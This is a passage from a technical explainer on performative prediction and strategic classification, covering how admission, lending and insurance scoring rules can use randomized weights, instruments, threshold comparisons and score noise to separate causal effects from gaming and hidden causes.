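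Retraining usually approaches a stable rule. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner give the standard condition, which is that people react weakly enough to a change in the weights, relative to how sharply the prediction error rises as the weights move away from the best fit. When this holds, each refit shrinks the distance to a unique stable rule by at least a fixed factor.

This convergence limits what the scorer can learn. Suppose one combination of features varies only between batches, because everyone in a batch makes the same change. In the first batch it is 0.1 steps away from its eventual average, and each refit halves the gap. With 1,000 applicants per batch and noise of variance 1, the standard error of its coefficient never falls below about 0.27, however many years the university keeps retraining. The first batch provides three quarters of the information the scorer will ever get about that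 coefficient.

*Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (Hardt, 2026) shows how much a scorer can learn from early changes in its predictions. In the simplest version of this model, the average outcome is a fixed signal plus a feedback coefficient times the published prediction. For example, a video platform may get longer watch times for videos that it predicts people will watch, because it displays them more prominently. Suppose the signal is 1 and the feedback coefficient is 0.5. A prediction of 0 leads to an average outcome of 1, and a prediction of 1 leads to 1.5. The outcome rose by half as much as the prediction, so the platform can infer that the feedback coefficient is 0.5, the signal is 1, and the stable prediction is 2. If the platform had started at 2, it would have observed 2 every time and could not have distinguished this case from a signal of 2 with no feedback. With several weights,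 the scorer needs changes in several linearly independent directions to separate the signal from the feedback.

The shop that never discovered its true demand had the same problem, which pricing researchers call incomplete learning. *Risk-Sensitive Learning and Pricing for Demand Response* (2016) describes how an electricity utility can get stuck this way when it sets each price as if its current estimates were correct. Refitting works better when something else keeps changing the decisions. *Learning to bid and bundle* cites a result by den Boer and Zwart that a seller with limited stock and repeated seasons does learn demand from a slightly modified version of such pricing, because the best price changes as the stock runs down. A law that made a lender drop a feature for a few years might provide similar variation in a score.

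A scorer can also refit on all past data and then choose at random among the rules it has used. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) proves that, for strongly convex losses, such a mixture approaches stability however people respond, meaning that, on average, no single alternative rule would have predicted much better on the data the mixture produced. If the mixture contains very different rules, people's responses keep varying and the scorer can learn from them. But in one of the paper's examples, nearly all the rules end up close to the same value, and a mixture of identical rules is no more informative than one fixed rule.

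### What the results assume

Bechavod and colleagues assume that people really change their features, that the costs of doing so are unrelated to their original features and to the noise in their outcomes, and that changing one feature doesn't change another. The last assumption fails if, for example, attending more classes raises grades, which in turn raise success. If attendance has no other effect, least squares can correctly give grades a coefficient of 1 and attendance a coefficient of 0. A university that then stopped rewarding attendance because it seemed useless would overlook its effect on grades.

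The assumption of linear costs, under which each person changes a single feature, is less essential. If everyone has the same quadratic costs, each batch adds at most one new direction, but later rules can add others if they move the features in different proportions.

Hidden common causes do more damage, because refitting can bring back an error that it had started to correct. In the earlier example, hidden wealth raises both cars and success, cars have no effect, and the old records give cars a coefficient of 0.5. Suppose cars improve by four times the weight the rule gives them, and the university starts from the rule (1, 0). Grades keep a weight of 1 throughout. After the first batch, the university gives cars a weight of 0.5, so the average car improves by two steps in the second batch. Least squares on both batches then lowers the weight to 0.33, because some of the variation in cars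 now comes from the rule and is unrelated to wealth.

The next two refits raise it to 0.37 and 0.39. As the weight settles, the average car changes less from batch to batch, so wealth again accounts for most of the variation in the records and the estimate slowly returns towards 0.5. Yet the averages from the first two batches were already enough to find the right answer, since cars improved by two steps and success did not change.

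## Using rule changes as an instrument when causes are hidden

In the car example, the university got the wrong answer because it ran least squares on individual records, which treats differences in cars due to wealth the same as differences due to the rule.

A feature that really affects the outcome can suffer from the same bias. Suppose one step in grades raises success by 0.5, and that family support, which the university does not record, raises both:

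grades = support + luck + 2·weight
success = 0.5·grades + support

Here "weight" is the published weight on grades, and support and luck are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1. If the weight never changes, least squares gives grades a coefficient of 0.5 + 1/2 = 1, twice the true value of 0.5. If half the applicants face a weight of 1 and the other half a weight of 2, the difference in weights adds 1 to the variance of grades, and the coefficient falls to 0.5 + 1/3, or about 0.83. To reduce the error to 0.05, changes in the weight would have to add nine times the original variance of grades.

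Harris and colleagues derive the general case, in which least squares returns β plus a term that depends on how the features covary with the hidden part of the outcome.

Adding the published weight to the regression as a control, much as one might control for the year, makes the problem worse. The control removes the differences in grades that the rule caused, keeps those that came from support, and puts the coefficient back at 1.

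### What makes a rule an instrument

An instrumental variable, or instrument, is a source of variation that changes a feature but is unrelated to the hidden causes. In a plain-language account of their work, Harris and colleagues imagine a researcher who finds that people who eat more ice cream are more likely to get sunburned. Sunny weather causes both. Suppose the researcher tosses a coin for each person and sends ice cream vouchers to the winners. The voucher is the instrument, because it leads the winners to eat more ice cream but is unrelated to the weather. If the winners get burned no more often than the losers, ice cream does not cause sunburn.

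A published rule can play the same part if it meets three conditions:

1. The rule changes the features.
2. It affects the outcome only by changing the recorded features.
3. It is unrelated to the hidden causes of the outcome.

In the model of Harris and colleagues, the first two conditions hold by construction, and the university can guarantee the third by drawing its weights at random. A real university can check the first in its own data by comparing the features of people who faced different weights. It mostly has to argue for the second, which fails if people respond by changing something unrecorded that affects their success, or if a high score itself helps them succeed.

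Extra rules allow a partial check of the conditions and the model. With a single feature, two weights are enough for an estimate, so a third weight gives another estimate to compare it with. If the two estimates differ by more than chance would explain, either a condition has failed or the model is wrong. If they agree, they could still share the same bias.

### Two regressions and a division

The university in the model of Harris and colleagues admits students on a rolling basis and can publish new weights for each applicant. It records the weights, the features and the outcome, and then estimates β in three steps:

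1. Regress the features on the published weights, with a constant. The slopes estimate G, the average response of each feature to each weight.
2. Regress the outcome on the published weights, with a constant. The slopes estimate Gβ, the gain in the outcome from each weight.
3. Solve for β by multiplying the second set of slopes by the inverse of the first.

This is a form of two-stage least squares. An equivalent version uses the weights to predict each person's features, then regresses the outcome on those predictions instead of the real features.

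The example with grades and family support looks like this:

| Published weight on grades | Average grades | Average success |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 2 | 4 | 2 |

For each unit of weight, average grades rise by 2 and average success rises by 1. Dividing the rise in success by the rise in grades gives 0.5, the true effect of grades on success.

With one feature and two rules, this method is the same as the earlier comparison of group averages, in which hidden causes cancel out. The regressions extend it to cases where every applicant faces different weights, so there are no groups to compare. The method needs only the average response, so it still works when people differ in how easily they improve their grades, even if those differences are related to their background.

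Harris and colleagues list rational responses and quadratic effort costs among their critical assumptions, and say that anyone relying on the estimates should verify these assumptions first. That seems stricter than necessary for estimating β. If the weights are random and the outcome is linear in the features, the weights can be related to the outcome only through the features people changed in response, whatever their reasons for changing them. The assumption of quadratic costs matters more for predicting how people would respond to an untried rule.

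The assumption that β is the same for everyone matters more. Suppose half the applicants raise their grades by two steps and gain 0.8 per step, while the other half raise them by one step and gain 0.2. The method gives 1.8/3 = 0.6, although the average effect of a step is 0.5, because it gives more weight to people who respond more.

### How much the rule has to vary

Theorem 2.1 of Harris and colleagues bounds the error. Leaving out constants and some logarithms, it says that with T people and d features, with probability at least 1 − δ, the distance between the estimate and β is at most about

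√( d·T·log(1/δ) ) / σ_min.

The denominator, σ_min, is the smallest singular value of the sum over all people of w·(x − b)ᵀ, where b is the estimated average of the features before people respond. It measures how strongly the weights and features move together in the combination of features where this link is weakest. If that link stays equally strong as people arrive, σ_min grows in proportion to T and the error shrinks like 1/√T.

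If the university draws each weight independently with standard deviation s, the bound becomes about

√( d·log(1/δ) ) / (s²·√T).

The weights can vary around any average, so the university can make small random changes to a rule it already considers reasonable. Harris and colleagues acknowledge that people may see random rules as unfair, and they let the scorer choose an acceptable s.

By this formula, halving s makes the bound four times as large. The actual standard error only doubles, because the proof uses the weights' largest possible value where their spread would be enough. In the example, weights of 1 and 2 give a standard error of about 1/√T, or 0.01 with 10,000 applicants. Weights of 1.45 and 1.55 are ten times closer together and give a standard error of about 0.1. The university would need a million applicants to get back to 0.01.

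A fixed rule is the limiting case, where s = 0 and the bound is infinite. The procedure would fail there regardless of the bound, because nobody can fit a slope when the weight is the same for everyone. For a single feature, outcomes from before the rule would supply the second weight needed, which is zero.

Very weak responses cause bias as well as imprecision. Suppose the university mistakenly publishes the same weight to both groups. The groups then differ in grades and support only by chance, and the method divides one chance difference by another. The result varies widely around 1, the least-squares estimate from before the rule varied. Having more students would not fix this. When the rule has a real but tiny effect, the estimate falls between 1 and the true value.

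The university should check the first regression before it trusts the final estimate. Economists often ask for an F statistic above 10. With one feature and one weight, this means the slope is more than about three times its standard error. With several features, the weights have to move each feature separately. If a unit of weight moves cars ten times as far as grades, then, other things being equal, the university needs about a hundred times as many people to learn the effect of grades as precisely as the effect of cars.

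Applicants may also respond to an earlier rule instead of the current one. *Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?* (2025) models people who know only earlier rules and react to the most recent one or to an average of them. If the university draws new weights at random every year and applicants prepare for last year's, this year's weights will be unrelated to their grades. The university should then use last year's weights as the instrument.

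### The simulated admissions experiment

Harris and colleagues tested the method on partly simulated data. They started from a public dataset of 1,000 students' high school grades, college grades and scores on the SAT, a standardized test that many American colleges use in admissions. They then simulated applicants who resembled these students but came from either an advantaged or a disadvantaged background, which the college could not see.

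| | Disadvantaged | Advantaged |
|---|---|---|
| Average SAT score before any response | 800 | 1000 |
| Average high school grades before any response | 1.8 | 2.2 |
| Average head start in college grades | 0.5 | 1.5 |

Disadvantaged applicants also needed more effort to improve. In the simulation, Harris and colleagues set the true effect of one high school grade point to 0.5 college grade points and assumed that the SAT had no effect. Least squares on the original data gives the SAT a small positive coefficient, reported as 0.0015 per point in the main text and 0.00085 in the appendix. They cite research to support their assumption about the SAT but accept that it may be contentious, and they say that the data are only illustrative.

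They ran the simulation ten times, for 5,000 rounds each, with a new applicant and new random weights in every round. Least squares estimated that an extra 100 SAT points raised college GPA by about 0.05 points, and more rounds did not correct this error. The instrumental estimate converged to zero, with an overall error that fell roughly as 1/√T.

The experiment confirms that the algebra works when its assumptions hold, and that 5,000 people can be enough. It is weaker evidence of how well the method would work at a real college. The simulated SAT responses averaged about 36 points for disadvantaged applicants and 91 for advantaged ones, which is the same order of magnitude as the average gain of about 46 points when real students retake the test. The rules were much less realistic. The weight on the SAT averaged 1 but varied so widely that more than a third of applicants would have faced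 a rule that penalized higher scores. If the weights varied a tenth as much, a college would need about a hundred times as many applicants, or half a million, to match the simulation's precision.

### When the applicants change along with the rule

Many universities would prefer to use past rule changes. Harris and colleagues note that the same regressions work on historical data, but then the weights may be related to the applicants' backgrounds.

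Suppose the university raises the weight on grades from 1 to 2 in the same year that a new scholarship attracts applicants whose family support is 0.4 higher on average. Grades rise by 2.4 and success by 0.5·2.4 + 0.4 = 1.6, so the estimated effect is 0.67 instead of 0.5. If the weight had risen by only 0.1, grades would have risen by 0.6 and success by 0.7, giving an estimate of 1.17, which is further from the true effect than the least-squares estimate was. The smaller the rule change, the more any difference between the groups biases the estimate, and a larger sample does not reduce this bias.

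Routine retraining is an intermediate case. This year's weights come from data on earlier applicants, so chance differences among this year's applicants cannot have influenced the weights. But if family support has been rising for a decade, it will have affected both that data and this year's applicants.

Sometimes a scorer changes its rule because the applicants have changed. Since 2013, Chilean university admissions have counted a ranking that compares each student's grades with those of the three previous classes at the same school. According to *AACRAO's Grade rankings agreed to be modified*, from an association of American registrars and admissions officers, the share of school graduates with an average above 6.0, on a scale that ends at 7, rose from 20% to 41% between 2011 and 2023. The ranking no longer distinguished well between applicants, so a new system will replace it from 2028.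 Anyone comparing students before and after 2028 would therefore mistake some of the changes that led to the new rule for its effects.

### When only admitted students have outcomes

A university never learns how rejected applicants would have done in its courses. *Affirmative Action Policies for Top-k Candidates Selection* (2019), for example, uses Chilean university data in which first-year grades exist only for admitted students. Lenders have the same problem with people they turn down.

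*Causal Strategic Learning with Competitive Selection* (Vo, Aadil and colleagues, 2023) proves that this can invalidate the instrument even if the university draws its weights at random, because different weights admit different students.

For example, suppose wealth is 0 for half the applicants and 1 for the rest, success equals wealth, and cars have no effect on success. The quality of each family's car starts equal to the family's wealth and rises by the published weight, which is 1 for some applicants and 2 for others. The score is the weight times the car's quality. The table shows what the university would conclude under three admission policies.

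| Who gets in | Weight 1: average car, success | Weight 2: average car, success | Estimated effect of the car |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 1.5, 0.5 | 2.5, 0.5 | 0 |
| Anyone with a score of at least 2 | 2, 1 | 2.5, 0.5 | −1 |
| The top half under each weight | 2, 1 | 3, 1 | 0 |

With the fixed cut-off, only rich applicants get in under the lower weight, but everyone gets in under the higher one. The extra students are poorer and do worse, so better cars seem to lower success. Admitting the top half solves the problem here, because everyone's car improves equally and the same families remain in the top half.

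The method of Vo and colleagues generalizes this. With several features, a change in the relative weights usually changes who ranks highest, but multiplying every weight by the same positive number does not, provided that everyone responds equally. So the university admits people by rank and publishes its rules in proportional pairs. Within each pair, the admitted students have the same mix of backgrounds, and

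difference in average outcomes = β·(difference in average features),

with both averages taken over admitted students only. Each pair gives one equation, so d features require at least d pairs with independent differences. Regressing the differences in outcomes on the differences in features then gives β. Vo and colleagues call this mean-shift linear regression.

Suppose again that β = (1, 0) and that cars respond four times as strongly as grades. Doubling the rule (0.8, 0.2) to (1.6, 0.4) raises average grades, average cars and success among admitted students by 0.8 each. Doubling (0.6, 0.4) raises grades by 0.6, cars by 1.6 and success by 0.6. Only the coefficients (1, 0) fit both results. The university needed four rules, where three would be enough if it saw everyone's outcomes, but none of the four put all the weight on cars.

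The method assumes that everyone has the same G. If some students improve more easily than others, doubling the weights helps them overtake the rest, which changes who is admitted. When Vo and colleagues let responses vary in simulations, their estimates became less accurate, but were still at least as accurate as those from least squares or the method of Harris and colleagues.

In the model, people want a high score for its own sake. But if the university admits by rank, doubling every weight doubles everyone's score without changing anyone's chance of admission. Applicants who care only about getting in would have no reason to respond to the larger weights, so the two rules in a pair would produce the same features and the university would learn nothing. The method needs another reward that depends on the score, such as a scholarship that pays more for each extra point.

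Competition between universities complicates this, because applicants respond to the rules of every university they might attend, and each university sees outcomes only for those who enrol there. Vo and colleagues therefore propose a protocol in which all the universities admit by rank and scale their weights in the same pair of rounds, though each may use its own multiple. They assume that all applicants value the universities in the same proportions, and that where applicants enrol depends only on which offers they receive. In a simulation with three colleges, estimates improved for all three when the last college joined the other two in following the protocol. The multiple can be 1, so a rival that admits by rank need only keep its weights unchanged during the two rounds, which might be easier to arrange than a joint experiment.

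Admitting some applicants by lottery could avoid much of this problem. Vo and colleagues used the simulation of Harris and colleagues but kept outcomes for only a quarter of the applicants. The original method gave a biased estimate when these were the top quarter, but not when they were a random quarter. So a university that assigned weights at random could also hold a lottery after everyone had applied, and use only the outcomes of applicants admitted through it. The university would have to accept some students it would normally reject, and it would need to admit many applicants by lottery to get a precise estimate.

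### Real rule changes

No published study seems to apply either estimator to a real scoring rule, though a limited search could have missed one. Several reforms come close to what such a study would need, and they show what would be difficult about doing one.

Tilley (2021), in *Inputs and Incentives in Education*, studied a reform in Stockholm that made grades the only criterion for admission to high school. Tilley used a difference-in-differences design, which compares changes over time between students affected by a reform and others, and found that the reform raised students' grades in compulsory school. This is good evidence that a real rule can change a feature. Using the reform to estimate how higher grades affect later success would also require assuming that it affected later success only through grades. But a new admission rule also changes which students attend which high schools,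 and that could easily affect later success directly.

Chile's grade ranking has a similar difficulty. Before the reform, as Reyes describes, university programmes ranked applicants by high school grades and a standardized test. The reform added a component based on how far a student's grades exceeded the historical average at the same school. Students could gain by learning more, and schools could help them by grading more generously. *Increased learning or GPA inflation?* (Fajnzylber, Lara and León, 2019) examines which of these happened. Students could also gain by moving to a school with a lower average. *Strategic Responses to College Admission Policies* (Concha-Arriagada, 2026) finds that students who stood to benefit from moving were about 50% more likely to change schools in their final year than similar students who did not stand to benefit. A late change of school might well affect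 how a student does at university, so the reform could have changed outcomes without changing what students knew.

Differences in weights between Chilean programmes are no easier to use as an instrument. Each programme announces its own weights, and the law school in *Affirmative Action Policies for Top-k Candidates Selection* gives 40% to grades and 10% to mathematics. But candidates choose their programmes after seeing their test results, and law applicants differ from engineering applicants in many ways unrelated to the weights.

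Insurers may be better placed than universities to try the method. They see claims from all the customers they cover, including those with poor scores, and they could vary the discount for each feature at random within a narrow range. They still wouldn't see later claims from customers who left because of the price.

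## Separating the effect of a score from the effect of the features behind it

A lender that gives an applicant a poor credit score usually charges a higher interest rate, and the higher payments make default more likely. The score changes the outcome even if the applicant changes nothing in response. In other settings a poor score improves the outcome, as when a school gives extra help to pupils it expects to drop out. Using the rule as an instrument requires that it affect the outcome only through the features, and both cases violate that condition.

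Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang (2022), in *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions*, study the effect of the score on its own. In their model people keep the features they have, the rule turns those features into a score s, and the score affects the outcome. The simplest version is

y = β·x + αs + noise,

where α is the effect of one point of score. For a lender, y might measure how much the borrower repays, with a positive α because a better score brings a lower rate. The model assumes that the rule matters only through the score it gives each person, and that one person's score doesn't affect anyone else's outcome.

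### One score for each person

Suppose income affects repayment, education does not, and a point of score raises repayment by 0.5. So β = (1, 0) and α = 0.5. The lender's rule is s = 0.6·income + 0.4·education. Substituting for s gives

y = 1.3·income + 0.2·education + noise.

A lender that regresses repayment on the two features will find a coefficient of 0.2 for education. Education looks causal only because the score uses it. Borrowers with more education repay more because the lender charges them less. If the lender dropped education from the score, the difference in repayment would disappear.

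Adding the score to the regression doesn't separate its effect from the effects of the features, because the score is an exact linear combination of the two features. For any number c, coefficients of (1 + 0.6c, 0.4c) for the features and 0.5 − c for the score fit the records equally well. This is the same tie as the one between grades and cars, with the score as the extra variable.

Proposition 3 of Mendler-Dünner and colleagues extends this to any score that is a deterministic function of the features, linear or not. The lender sees each set of features with only one score, which statisticians call a lack of overlap. A model that leaves out the score and includes its effect in the effects of the features will therefore fit the records as well as the true model does. *Causal Estimation with Functional Confounders* (2021) describes the same problem in genetics, where researchers estimate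 the ancestry of a population from the same genetic variants whose effects they want to measure.

*Dissecting Performative Prediction* suggests that a bank could account for the effect of interest rates by predicting default conditional on the rate. That works only if similar applicants have paid different rates, which a fixed rule for setting rates prevents.

A second rule can separate the two effects. If the lender gives a comparable group of applicants scores that use weights of (0.8, 0.2), the regression coefficients become (1.4, 0.1). The weight on income rises by 0.2 and the income coefficient rises by 0.1, so α is 0.1/0.2 = 0.5. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues describe three ways to separate the effects with only one rule.

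### Adding noise to the score

If the lender adds a small random amount to every score, applicants with the same features get different scores, and any systematic difference in repayment between them must come from the score. By Proposition 4, the lender can then evaluate a new rule from its old data as long as, for every set of features, the new rule's scores are among those the old rule could have given. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues call this condition output overlap. Laplace noise, which some organisations add to published figures to protect privacy, can take any value, so the condition holds for every new rule. If the noise is at most half a point, the condition holds only for rules that move each person's score by half a point or less.

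In the linear model, the standard error of α is σ/(τ√n), where σ is the standard deviation of the noise in the outcome and τ is the standard deviation of the noise in the score. With σ = 1 and 10,000 borrowers, the standard error is 0.01 if τ = 1 and 0.1 if τ = 0.1.

A lender in South Africa has used random interest rates, although Mendler-Dünner and colleagues doubt that anyone can currently observe them, given the regulation of lenders. In *Observing Unobservables*, Karlan and Zinman (2009) randomized the rates in 58,000 loan offers mailed to the lender's former clients. Each letter showed one random rate, and the borrower learned the actual contract rate, also random, only after agreeing to the first. The contract rate therefore could not influence who chose to borrow. Comparing people who accepted the same offer but got different contract rates isolates the effect of the contract rate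 on repayment. The credit score doesn't have to be random in such a design, provided it affects repayment only through the rate.

A scorer might first want to know whether its scores have any effect. Gower-Winter and Krempl (2026), in *Actions Have Consequences*, propose randomly giving each person one of two predictions and testing whether outcomes differ between the two groups. Comparing people by the model's actual predictions would be misleading, because a good model gives different predictions to people whose outcomes would have differed anyway.

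They also derive a formula for the minimum sample size. It requires about 340 people in each group to detect a fall in repayment from 90% to 85%, but at that size the test would miss such a fall about half the time. A lender that wants to detect it four times out of five needs about 690 in each group. The test can also miss an effect that helps some people and harms others by similar amounts, because it compares only the overall outcomes of the two groups.

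### A score more complicated than the truth

Even without noise, the shape of the score can sometimes reveal its effect. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues give an example in which the outcome is linear in the feature and the score, while the score itself is quadratic in the feature. With numbers, let

y = x + 0.5s and s = x + 0.2x².

The records then show y = 1.5x + 0.1x². Suppose the scorer fits y = bx + as. Matching the terms in x² gives 0.2a = 0.1, so a = 0.5. Matching the terms in x gives b + a = 1.5, so b = 1. Both answers are correct. If the score had no x² term, the scorer would have only the second equation and could not separate a from b.

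Proposition 5 generalizes the example. The scorer must know a class of functions that contains the direct effect of the features, and the score must not be a multiple of any function in that class. The score's effect must also be linear and simply add to the features' direct effect.

This method depends on the assumption that the feature's direct effect is simple. If the score had no effect and the feature's own effect were 1.5x + 0.1x², the records would be identical. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues argue that modern predictive models are often more complex than the relation they describe, and that there is little reason for features and scores to affect outcomes in similar ways. But scorers choose their formulas to predict the outcome, so if a lender's score curves upwards with income, repayment may well have curved upwards with income before the lender scored anybody. A scorer should therefore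 use this method only with independent reason to think the direct effect is simple, such as records from before the score existed.

### Comparing people on either side of a threshold

Many scorers turn a score into a few categories. Suppose a lender charges a low rate to applicants with an income of at least 5 and a high rate to the rest, and that

y = income + 2 for those with the low rate
y = income for those with the high rate.

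If incomes are spread evenly from 0 to 10, average repayment is 9.5 in the first group and 2.5 in the second. Most of that difference of 7 comes from income. But repayment is close to 5 just below the threshold and close to 7 just above it. Income is almost the same on both sides, so the jump of 2 is the effect of the rate. Economists call this comparison a regression discontinuity design.

Mendler-Dünner and colleagues show in Proposition 6 that such a jump gives the effect for everyone if the features affect the outcome smoothly and the category has the same effect whatever a person's features are. Within a group that pays the same rate, repayment then changes with income only because of income itself. The lender can add up these changes to get the whole direct effect of income, and any remaining difference between the groups is due to the rate.

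If the rate affects rich and poor borrowers differently, the jump shows only its effect on borrowers near the threshold. *The Causal Effect of First-Time Academic Failure on University Dropout* (2026) compares students just above and below a pass mark and finds that those who narrowly failed a course were less likely to drop out over the next one or two years. This comparison does not show whether failing by a wide margin has the same effect.

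A threshold comparison can reverse the conclusion from a simple comparison of groups. *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools* (Perdomo, Britton and colleagues, 2023) studies a system that predicts whether each eighth-grade pupil will finish high school on time. The system adds a margin of about 0.03 on either side of the predicted probability and compares the resulting range with a cut-off of 0.785. It labels pupils high-risk if their whole range is below the cut-off, moderate-risk if the range includes it, and low-risk if the whole range is above it. The state advises schools to help high-risk pupils first.

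| Change of label | Simple difference in on-time graduation | Estimate near the threshold | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low to moderate risk | about −14 points | +2.2 points | −2.7 to 7.1 |
| Moderate to high risk | more than −13 points | +4.8 points | −2 to 11.6 |

The simple differences make the labels look harmful, mostly because the system is good at finding pupils who are likely to drop out. Near the thresholds, both estimates are positive, as one would expect if the extra help worked. But both intervals include zero, so this is weak evidence that the labels helped anyone. Perdomo and colleagues had graduation results for about 215,000 pupils, but only 1,888 were close enough to the threshold to be used in the estimate for the high-risk label.

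The comparison requires that people just above and just below the threshold are otherwise alike. This is plausible in Wisconsin, since a pupil could hardly aim for one side of a cut-off in a model with more than 40 features. It is much less plausible for a published admission rule, because applicants just short of the cut-off have a reason to reach it. Many people just above it would then have made an effort to get there, and their outcomes might differ because of that effort or whatever made it easy for them.

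Chance errors in measurement can make people on the two sides of a threshold more comparable. A student who takes the same test twice rarely gets the same mark, so luck partly determines who passes. *Noise-Induced Randomization in Regression Discontinuity Designs* (2020) uses known or estimable measurement error as a source of randomization. The approach suits educational and medical tests, but some thresholds don't involve a quantity measured with error.

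### Testing the three methods on simulated data

Mendler-Dünner and colleagues tried all three methods on partly simulated data. They started from 195,665 Californian records in a 2018 census survey and fitted a linear rule that predicted income from features such as age, occupation and education. They then generated new outcomes from y = β·x + αs + noise, with β taken from a regression on the original data and noise of variance 1. They trained two models on these outcomes, one using only the features and the other also using the score, and tested how well each predicted outcomes under a very different rule, fitted to randomly shuffled incomes. They repeated the experiment ten times.

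In the first version, the score s was deterministic and almost equal to β·x. The outcomes under the old rule were therefore close to both (1 + α)s and (1 + α)β·x, and the data did not favour either formula. The model with access to the score learned the first formula, and the other model learned the second.

Suppose that α = 0.5 and that, under the new rule, a person has a β·x of 10 and a score of 4. The true average outcome is 10 + 0.5·4 = 12. The model that uses the score predicts 1.5·4 = 6, which is 6 too low, and the model that ignores it predicts 1.5·10 = 15, which is 3 too high. Adding the score as an input therefore doubles the error. In general, the model with the score is wrong by the difference between β·x and the new score, while the model without it is wrong by α times that difference. So adding the score makes predictions worse whenever α is below 1, and the increase in error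 is largest when the score has little effect.

The researchers then changed how the old rule produced its scores. In one version they added noise of variance 1, in another they gave the rule squares and products of the features, and in a third they rounded its scores to four values. In all three, the model with the score predicted about as well as a model trained on data from the new rule itself. The error of the model without the score still grew with α.

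In further tests where small neural networks produced both the scores and the direct effect of the features, adding the score helped once the scoring network had more than the three hidden units in the true relation. Even slight noise in the score was enough to separate its effect from that of the features. This is less surprising with about 200,000 records, because noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 then already gives α a standard error of about 0.02.

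In another set of tests, the researchers fitted a linear model to a nonlinear relation. Adding the score still helped in most cases, but it slightly reduced accuracy when the score had almost no effect. A score is usually correlated with the outcome, and a model that misrepresents how the features relate to the outcome can wrongly attribute that correlation to an effect of the score.

These simulations are good evidence that ordinary regression can recover the effect of a score when the assumptions hold. They provide little evidence about how often a real scorer could rely on the second or third method, because the researchers generated the data to fit those assumptions.

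### Recording scores and changing them gradually

None of these methods works unless the scorer has kept the scores. A lender that stores only features and repayments will estimate the combined coefficients, (1.3, 0.2) in the earlier example, and these stop being correct when the rule changes. Proposition 1 of Mendler-Dünner and colleagues gives the cost. With squared error, a model that predicts perfectly from the features under the old rule will have an extra error under a new one of

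α² × the average squared difference between new and old scores.

If α = 0.5 and the new rule moves everyone's score by two points, the extra error is 1. When the noise in the outcome also has variance 1, this doubles the total squared error.

A lender that still has its old formula can recompute deterministic scores later. It can't recover random noise, or a loan officer's decision to override the score, unless it recorded them at the time. It should therefore store the score, the version of the rule and the rate it actually charged along with each person's features. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues note that public benchmark datasets rarely include this information.

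Even with good records, predictions about a new rule become less reliable the more it differs from the old one. Suppose the lender's estimate of α is too high by 0.1. In the records, the estimated effects of the features offset this error, so predictions under the old rule stay accurate. But if the new rule raises an applicant's score by one point, the prediction is off by 0.1, and if it raises the score by five points, by 0.5. A large change also gives people scores that nobody like them has had before, and an effect that looked linear may level off at those scores. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues therefore recommend changing a rule in small steps and collecting new data after each.

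When people affect one another, an experiment's estimate can differ even more from the effect of changing the rule. Suppose a pupil's own score raises their outcome by 0.5 per point, and the average score of their friends raises it by another 0.2 per point. Randomly changing one pupil's score would measure only the 0.5 effect, but a new rule that raised everyone's score by a point would raise each pupil's outcome by 0.7.

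### When people also change their features

The model of Mendler-Dünner and colleagues leaves out people changing their features in response to a score, which is what most of this literature is about. A published score can change both the features and the outcome, in which case the scorer has to estimate both effects at once.

In the earlier example, family support affects both grades and success, each unit of weight raises average grades by 2, and each step in grades raises success by 0.5. Suppose the university also gives scholarships to high scorers, who then need fewer hours of paid work, so each point of score raises success by another 0.1. The score is the weight times the applicant's grades, and the university assigns the weights at random.

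| Weight on grades | Average grades | Average score | Average success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 1.2 |
| 2 | 4 | 8 | 2.8 |

If the university compares only the last two rows and ignores the scholarships, it will divide 1.6 by 2 and conclude that a step in grades raises success by 0.8. With all three rows, it has two equations, 2b + 2a = 1.2 and 4b + 8a = 2.8, where b is the effect of grades and a is the effect of the score. The only solution is b = 0.5 and a = 0.1. The extra rule separates the two effects because doubling the weight doubles average grades but quadruples the average score.

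## Faking, hidden effort and imperfect responses

The last calculation could separate the effect of grades from the effect of the score because the recorded grades were the students' real grades. The instrument method divides a rise in success by a rise in recorded grades. If some applicants alter their transcripts, this raises recorded grades without raising success.

In the earlier example, now without the scholarships, one step in grades raises success by 0.5, and each unit of weight raises recorded grades by two steps. This time only half a step of that rise comes from studying, and the other one and a half come from altered transcripts.

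| Weight on grades | Recorded grades | Real grades | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 4 | 1 | 0.5 |

The university cannot see the third column, so it divides 0.25 by 2 and concludes that a one-step rise in grades raises success by 0.125. With one feature, the estimate always equals the true effect multiplied by the share of the response that is real, which is a quarter here. If nobody studied and everyone altered their transcripts, the estimate would be 0, and grades would appear to have no effect on success, just like cars.

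Assigning the weights at random doesn't prevent this. It makes the two groups of applicants alike at the start, but faking increases with the reward, so recorded grades still overstate real ones by more in the group with the higher weight. Ordinary clerical errors don't cause this bias, because they are equally common under every weight.

A third weight may not reveal the problem. If faking and studying both grow in proportion to the weight, a weight of 3 gives recorded grades of 6 and success of 0.75, so the estimate is 0.125 again. But forging a transcript risks expulsion however small the change, so perhaps nobody forges one until the weight reaches 2. Then recorded grades are 0, 0.5 and 4 at weights of 0, 1 and 2. The first two weights give an estimate of 0.5 and the last two give about 0.07, a gap large enough that the university should be suspicious.

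The figure of 0.125 correctly predicts how much success would rise for each extra step in recorded grades, as long as the university keeps checking transcripts as loosely as before. It stops being correct once the university checks them properly.

Sometimes someone other than the person being scored fakes the record. *Alternative Microfoundations for Strategic Classification* (Jagadeesan, Mendler-Dünner and Hardt, 2021) describes New York's high school exit exams. Before 2012, unusually many scores fell just above the cut-offs because teachers were raising marks as they graded. This pattern disappeared after the state changed its grading procedures. Björkegren and colleagues mention a Colombian welfare programme in which local officials learned the eligibility formula. Camacho and Conover found that the manipulation that followed was worth 7% of the national health and social security budget.

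A faker can also invent an entire applicant. Björkegren and colleagues cite a news report that a fraudster used 30 SIM cards to work out how a phone-based lender approved loans, then took $30,000 in one day and disappeared.

### What an audit adds

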